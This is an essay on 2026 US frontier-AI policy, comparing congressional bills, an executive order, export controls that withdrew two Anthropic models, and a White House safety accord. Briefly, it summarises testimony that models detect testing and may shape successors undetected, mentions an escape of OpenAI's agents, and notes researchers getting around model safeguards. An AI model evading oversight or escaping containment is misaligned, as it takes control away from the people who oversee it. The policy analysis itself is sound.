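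This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's procedure, under which the government would have to sue to stop a release. The Senate negotiators would make the company sue before it could release a model. Court delays hurt whichever side has to sue, and a few months matter a great deal when developers release new models several times a year.

The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The draft would also have displaced state AI laws, which is why advocacy groups sent their September letter to the Senate's leaders.

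Gold reported on 10 September that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. LaCasse attributes the talks largely to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, but Coxon had resigned only in the week of Gold's report. Work on the draft must have begun before then, so his warning more likely added urgency to the talks than started them.

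The talks had not produced a law by early December. In late October, Stanciuc still described the FRONTIER Act as the main AI safety bill before Congress, which suggests that the senators had not introduced a rival. Cruz had raised the possibility of a committee markup in September, after cancelling an earlier one to focus on child safety. The negotiations also overlapped with Anthropic's drafting, since Mowshowitz says its text circulated as late as September. Cimino did not name the offices that received the text, so it is unclear whether the Senate negotiators were among them.

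### The SAFE AI Act beside the other proposals

In November, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act (the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) before the bill itself. The sponsors proposed compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks of companies' work and civil penalties. Jacobs's office said the government would have "targeted emergency authority" over models that posed a serious and immediate danger.

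| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a model | State law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI framework, June | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | None for CAISI | Displaced for the same risks |
| Anthropic framework, June | Testing regime modelled on aviation | Government can block or reverse failed deployments | Kept unless Congress is at least as strict |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Displaced on three subjects |
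| Senate draft, September, as reported | Still in dispute | Government; the company can sue | Displaced |
| Anthropic draft, October | Registered evaluators | A court, if Commerce proves its case | Displaced on three subjects, plus a bar on suspending models |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Outside checks with government oversight | Emergency authority for serious, immediate danger | Kept; states can be stricter |

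The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let a developer release a model without approval unless the government intervened. OpenAI's proposal would add a compulsory test but would not require approval. None of the three would create a licensing system like those Gladstone AI and the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024.

The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier would not begin for at least a year. To shorten the wait, Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that the government do the testing itself at first, then hand it to approved private bodies if a healthy market develops. The government would always keep the authority to step in. This would avoid much of the delay Khan feared, but it would require a much larger CAISI.

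### Testimony on automated research

Congress was more worried about automated AI research in the autumn than in the summer. On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by having AI do the research, and estimated that there was about a 50 per cent chance they would automate it by the end of 2028.

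His argument in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is mainly about oversight. He argued that once AI systems do most of the research, human staff will depend on the systems' own explanations of what they are doing. He expected misbehaviour to become harder to detect at the same time, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking. He feared that a badly aligned system could then shape its successors before anyone noticed.

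Kokotajlo wanted far more transparency, complaining that the evaluation group METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. He also wanted the government to redirect computing power. By recent estimates, both companies used about half of theirs for AI research and development, and he suggested reducing this to roughly 10 per cent. A company with a million chips would then use 100,000 for research instead of 500,000, and could use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

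A cap of this kind would be easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous traits, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might become. But they would have to decide what counts as research. A company could train its next model on customers' requests and describe this as product improvement rather than research, so the definition would need careful drafting.

The SAFE AI Act would also limit automated AI research, and its sponsors released their outline seven weeks after the hearing. No documented link connects the bill to the hearing. Kokotajlo was addressing senators and named no bill in his spoken testimony, and the House sponsors credited "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" without naming anyone. The idea was also common by then. Amodei had called for slower capability gains in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and later listed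 a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Cimino had said such ideas were too new for the October draft.

A different House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has a much clearer origin. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors without human help. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill "responds directly" to a statement published in July, in which over 1,300 people at the main AI developers, including some chief executives, asked the United States to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. The bill covers only part of that request, and the office's comment doesn't show who wrote it.

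### What companies and nonprofits bring to a draft

AI companies have information that legislators need and often cannot get elsewhere, such as how the companies' security works, how much computing power goes to research and what went wrong when their agents escaped. This knowledge seems to have improved Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim, otherwise one of the bill's harshest critics, thought its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

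The companies' interests are clearest in the rules about who can restrain them. Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary treatment after the events of June. At the time, it was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company urging everyone to slow down was also winning the race. A slower pace would hurt a firm in that position less than it would hurt its rivals, though the firm has much to lose from a sudden order to withdraw a product.

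The October draft's requirements for evaluators were light, so it is poor evidence for critics' usual charge that Anthropic seeks heavy rules that would burden smaller competitors and open-source developers. It protected Anthropic mainly from the government. A legislator could reasonably borrow the technical provisions from a draft like this and write the enforcement sections without the company's help.

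Nonprofits have interests at stake too, though they have less to gain financially from any particular clause. A group whose donors worry about human extinction loses little by supporting a rule that delays a useful medicine or drives a small developer out of business. Groups that work on auditing become more important if Congress requires audits. Nonprofits' funding also overlaps with the industry's, since Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic and Anthropic gave money to Public First Action.

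The reaction to the draft is some evidence that these ties do not determine what advocates say. Encode had worked with Anthropic on SB 53 but attacked its bill within days. Donors probably have more influence over which problems get a full-time expert than over what the expert concludes. As a result, AI policy has many specialists in catastrophic risk and audits, and fewer people studying what the public would lose if a rule blocked a safe model.

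Congress could depend less on both kinds of drafter by gathering its own information. According to LaCasse, House Democrats began preparing in September for a select committee on AI with subpoena power, which they could create after winning the chamber. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu are leading the effort, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is reportedly open to it. The main resistance may come from Democrats on committees that already oversee AI, who would have to share that authority.

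## What Congress has enacted and what the executive has done without it

Members of Congress introduce many AI bills and pass very few. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145 introduced and one passed in the 119th Congress between its start in January 2025 and late February 2026. For the 118th Congress, Stanford University's AI Index counted 181 AI-related bills in 2023, and MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted 107 in 2024. Each organisation uses its own definition of an AI bill, so the figures cannot be added together or used to show a trend. None of the bills from the 118th Congress became a law regulating frontier developers.

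Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists by name bills that the law firm selected, and it treats a House bill and its Senate companion as one entry. On 3 August 2026 it showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. Of the 27 entries in the section on civil liberties and consumer protection, one is that act, one had passed the Senate, and 25 had only been introduced.

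The bill that passed the Senate would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. In June the House passed a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots. Both measures address harms that constituents have already suffered, which probably helps explain why they advanced and bills about catastrophic risk did not.

### Provisions inside the defence acts

Counts of AI bills miss most of what Congress has enacted on advanced AI, because it sits inside the annual defence authorisation acts.

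| Defence act | What it does | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2021 | Orders a voluntary framework for managing AI risks | NIST |
| Fiscal 2024 | Orders a "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws in foundation models used for defence | Defense Department |
| Fiscal 2025 | States that AI should not weaken the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody directly; it is a statement of policy |
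| Fiscal 2026 | Creates an AI Futures Steering Committee | Defense Department |
| Fiscal 2026 | Creates a team to set common methods for assessing AI models | Defense Department |
| Fiscal 2026 | Orders a security framework against theft of and tampering with AI | Defense contractors, through their contracts |

Section 1535 of the 2026 act required the Defense Department to set up the steering committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast advances in AI, including progress towards artificial general intelligence, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and control advanced systems. It has no power over AI companies. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and it closes at the end of that year.

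It is hard to trace these provisions to outside groups. In March 2025, nine months before the act created a committee to do something similar, RAND's Jim Mitre urged a Senate armed services subcommittee to prepare for the sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence. The timing and audience are consistent with his having influenced the act, but the subcommittee had invited him because it was already interested. The contractor framework covers the theft of models, which RAND's Jeff Alstott wanted all large developers to guard against, but the framework applies only to companies that sell to the military. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a stricter rule on nuclear weapons in 2023, which would have denied federal money for any launch without meaningful human control.

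Congress also influences AI policy through spending. According to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), a spending package for fiscal 2026 provided at least $55 million for NIST's existing work on measuring AI, but no more than $10 million for CAISI, the federal testing centre.

No federal statute yet requires a frontier developer to test a model for catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework or report an incident. In 2026 the executive branch pursued some of the same aims through requests, existing powers and pressure.

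### The June order on early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general, but no particular statute. That general authority is enough because the order instructs agencies and only asks companies to cooperate. President Biden needed the Defense Production Act in 2023 because he wanted to compel companies to report.

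The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and officials choose these partners together.

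The order covers a model based only on its hacking ability. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered, although biological weapons were central to Biden's order and to most of the think-tank proposals before it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other problems with the order. Major developers could decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, and in its 2027 budget the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new clearinghouse that will coordinate the repair of software flaws. Collecting sensitive model details in federal systems also gives hackers a reason to attack those systems.

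The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers or whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments, Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

### The letter that withdrew two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get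 around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The letter imposed a licence requirement for foreigners but did not forbid Americans to use the models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone worldwide.

The letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm found no precedent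 for using it to restrict every foreign person.

A more basic problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is generally not an export, provided they transfer no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI, since a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

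Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. The essay answers that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting the source code. The essay's reading of the existing rules seems the better one, though distillation at scale may be a greater security problem than their drafters anticipated.

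Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that Commerce lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt. Trump's administration had also abandoned Biden's AI diffusion rule in 2025, including a new export category for model weights that might have given officials a stronger legal basis.

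Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Because Commerce backed down, companies still did not know whether it could do the same again.

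Members of Congress asked about the Commerce Department's decision to take two of the world's most capable models away from their users, but they did not change the law. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, shows that lawmakers were questioning the new use of export powers within a week. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

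### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The autumn measures have even less basis in law. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, while Trump has called it "morally binding".

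President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October to coordinate federal policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the name follows an order for the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A president can organise his own officials without asking Congress, but doing so gives them no new power over companies.

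*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's first official meeting, on 15 October. The group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. The leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" but discussed no new laws or rules.

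In early December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

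A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Each company will also write the standards for its own controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would instead license the verifiers and set minimum standards. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories.

The accord may still have some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims by most businesses, so it could bring a case against a company that falsely told the public it had kept its promises. After June, developers also knew that the government might find a way to withdraw a model if relations broke down.

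### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without saying so. He made this argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to it in the Lawfare article. He accepts that no single step creates a licence, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it.

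His best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested this, and chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI had planned a broad release but held it back until officials agreed, which in practice is very close to needing a licence.

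The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Conner regards the export controls as an implicit threat that makes this assurance worthless, and critics on the right agree with much of that. In June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

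The action against Anthropic followed a report about a specific security flaw and came before the voluntary framework existed, so Conner goes too far when he suggests that the government was punishing companies for refusing to cooperate. No developer has publicly refused a request to delay a release, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. The evidence shows that officials controlled two releases in June and July, but there is less evidence that they have controlled releases since.

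His warning about secrecy holds whether or not "licensing" is the right word. He imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and withholds it from the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but because the framework is unpublished, the public could not easily find out if it did. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 licensing bill, which critics called authoritarian, would at least have given applicants written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

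Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision.

### Why the bills stall

Committee jurisdiction is one obstacle to passing a broad AI bill. A House bill that covers several committees' subjects usually goes to all of them, and each can delay it or demand changes. The GAAIA draft had 45 sections, on subjects ranging from cybersecurity to schools and labour statistics. The sponsors reduced the problem by introducing the frontier-model part separately as the FRONTIER Act, but that bill still went to two committees.

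A bill also needs help from party leaders, who control the House schedule and can stop a bill by leaving it off. Bullock noted that neither Jay Obernolte nor Lori Trahan, who wrote GAAIA, appeared to have their leaders' backing. Twenty representatives asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings on the escape of OpenAI's agents, but a congressional aide told Irwin that such requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". In September Johnson warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (AFP, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026).

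Congress was also short of time. In early September the House had about six working weeks left in the year. Only one of those fell before the November elections, because leaders had cancelled two others so that members could campaign. Irwin expected Congress to do little after the elections except finish the defence act.

That dependence on the defence act affects which ideas become law. Pentagon studies and limits on chip exports fit naturally into a defence bill. Audits of private companies, incident reporting and whistleblower protection belong mainly to other committees, whose leaders can object to including them. A proposal's chances therefore depend partly on whether its advocates can present it as a matter of national security.

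The shortage of technical staff slows bills too. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote detailed reports for committees, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since taken on some of this work. Companies and advocacy groups often disagree, and a legislator without independent advice has good reason to wait.

The dispute over state law also makes agreement harder. Many Republicans will not accept new federal requirements unless Congress overrides state rules, and many Democrats and some Republicans will not accept that trade. Meanwhile, the White House has been getting commitments from the largest developers without a statute, so it has little reason to push for one.

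Bills still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can introduce the same text again, but the committees have to start over.

### Does testimony change bills?

Several cases in this field begin with a witness at a hearing, but research on hearings covers who gets invited more than what witnesses achieve. Ban, Park and You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 to examine how the mix of witnesses varied between committees and over time, and how much analytical information different kinds of witness provided. They found that a committee's aims, resources and relations with the executive branch help explain whom it calls.

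The data cover all subjects and end before the surge of AI hearings in 2023. They also cannot show that a witness changed a bill, because chairs can invite people who already agree with them. A better test would compare drafts of a bill from before and after its hearing with drafts of similar bills that had no hearing, but congressional offices rarely publish early drafts.

An experiment on state legislators gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 legislators about AI policy, choosing at random which version each received. Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information did. The experiment measured responses such as clicks on links, not votes or changes to bills. Still, it suggests that telling a good story may matter as much as presenting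 data when a think tank first tries to get a legislator's attention.

### The Congress that starts in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they will chair the committees, schedule the hearings and issue most subpoenas. They will find it much easier to investigate the unpublished framework than to pass a law, because Trump can veto a bill and they will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. A frontier AI statute in 2027 or 2028 would therefore probably need support from both parties and a president willing at least to let it become law.

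In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, the Center for American Progress proposes a temporary committee with members from both chambers. The think tank considers the threat from automated AI research serious and urgent enough to justify one. A joint committee could hear the evidence once, instead of a dozen committees each hearing part of it. It would go further than the House select committee some Democrats have been planning by including senators from the start.

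The usefulness of a special committee on AI would depend on the powers Congress gave it. In 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI, which Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led, published 89 recommendations but had no authority to send a bill to the floor. Congress gave far more power to a joint select committee on the budget deficit in 2011. Any plan that committee approved would have gone to both chambers for a guaranteed vote, without amendments, but its 12 members, six from each party, failed to agree on a plan. A similar committee on AI could get around the problems of jurisdiction and floor time, but its members would still have to settle the argument over state law.
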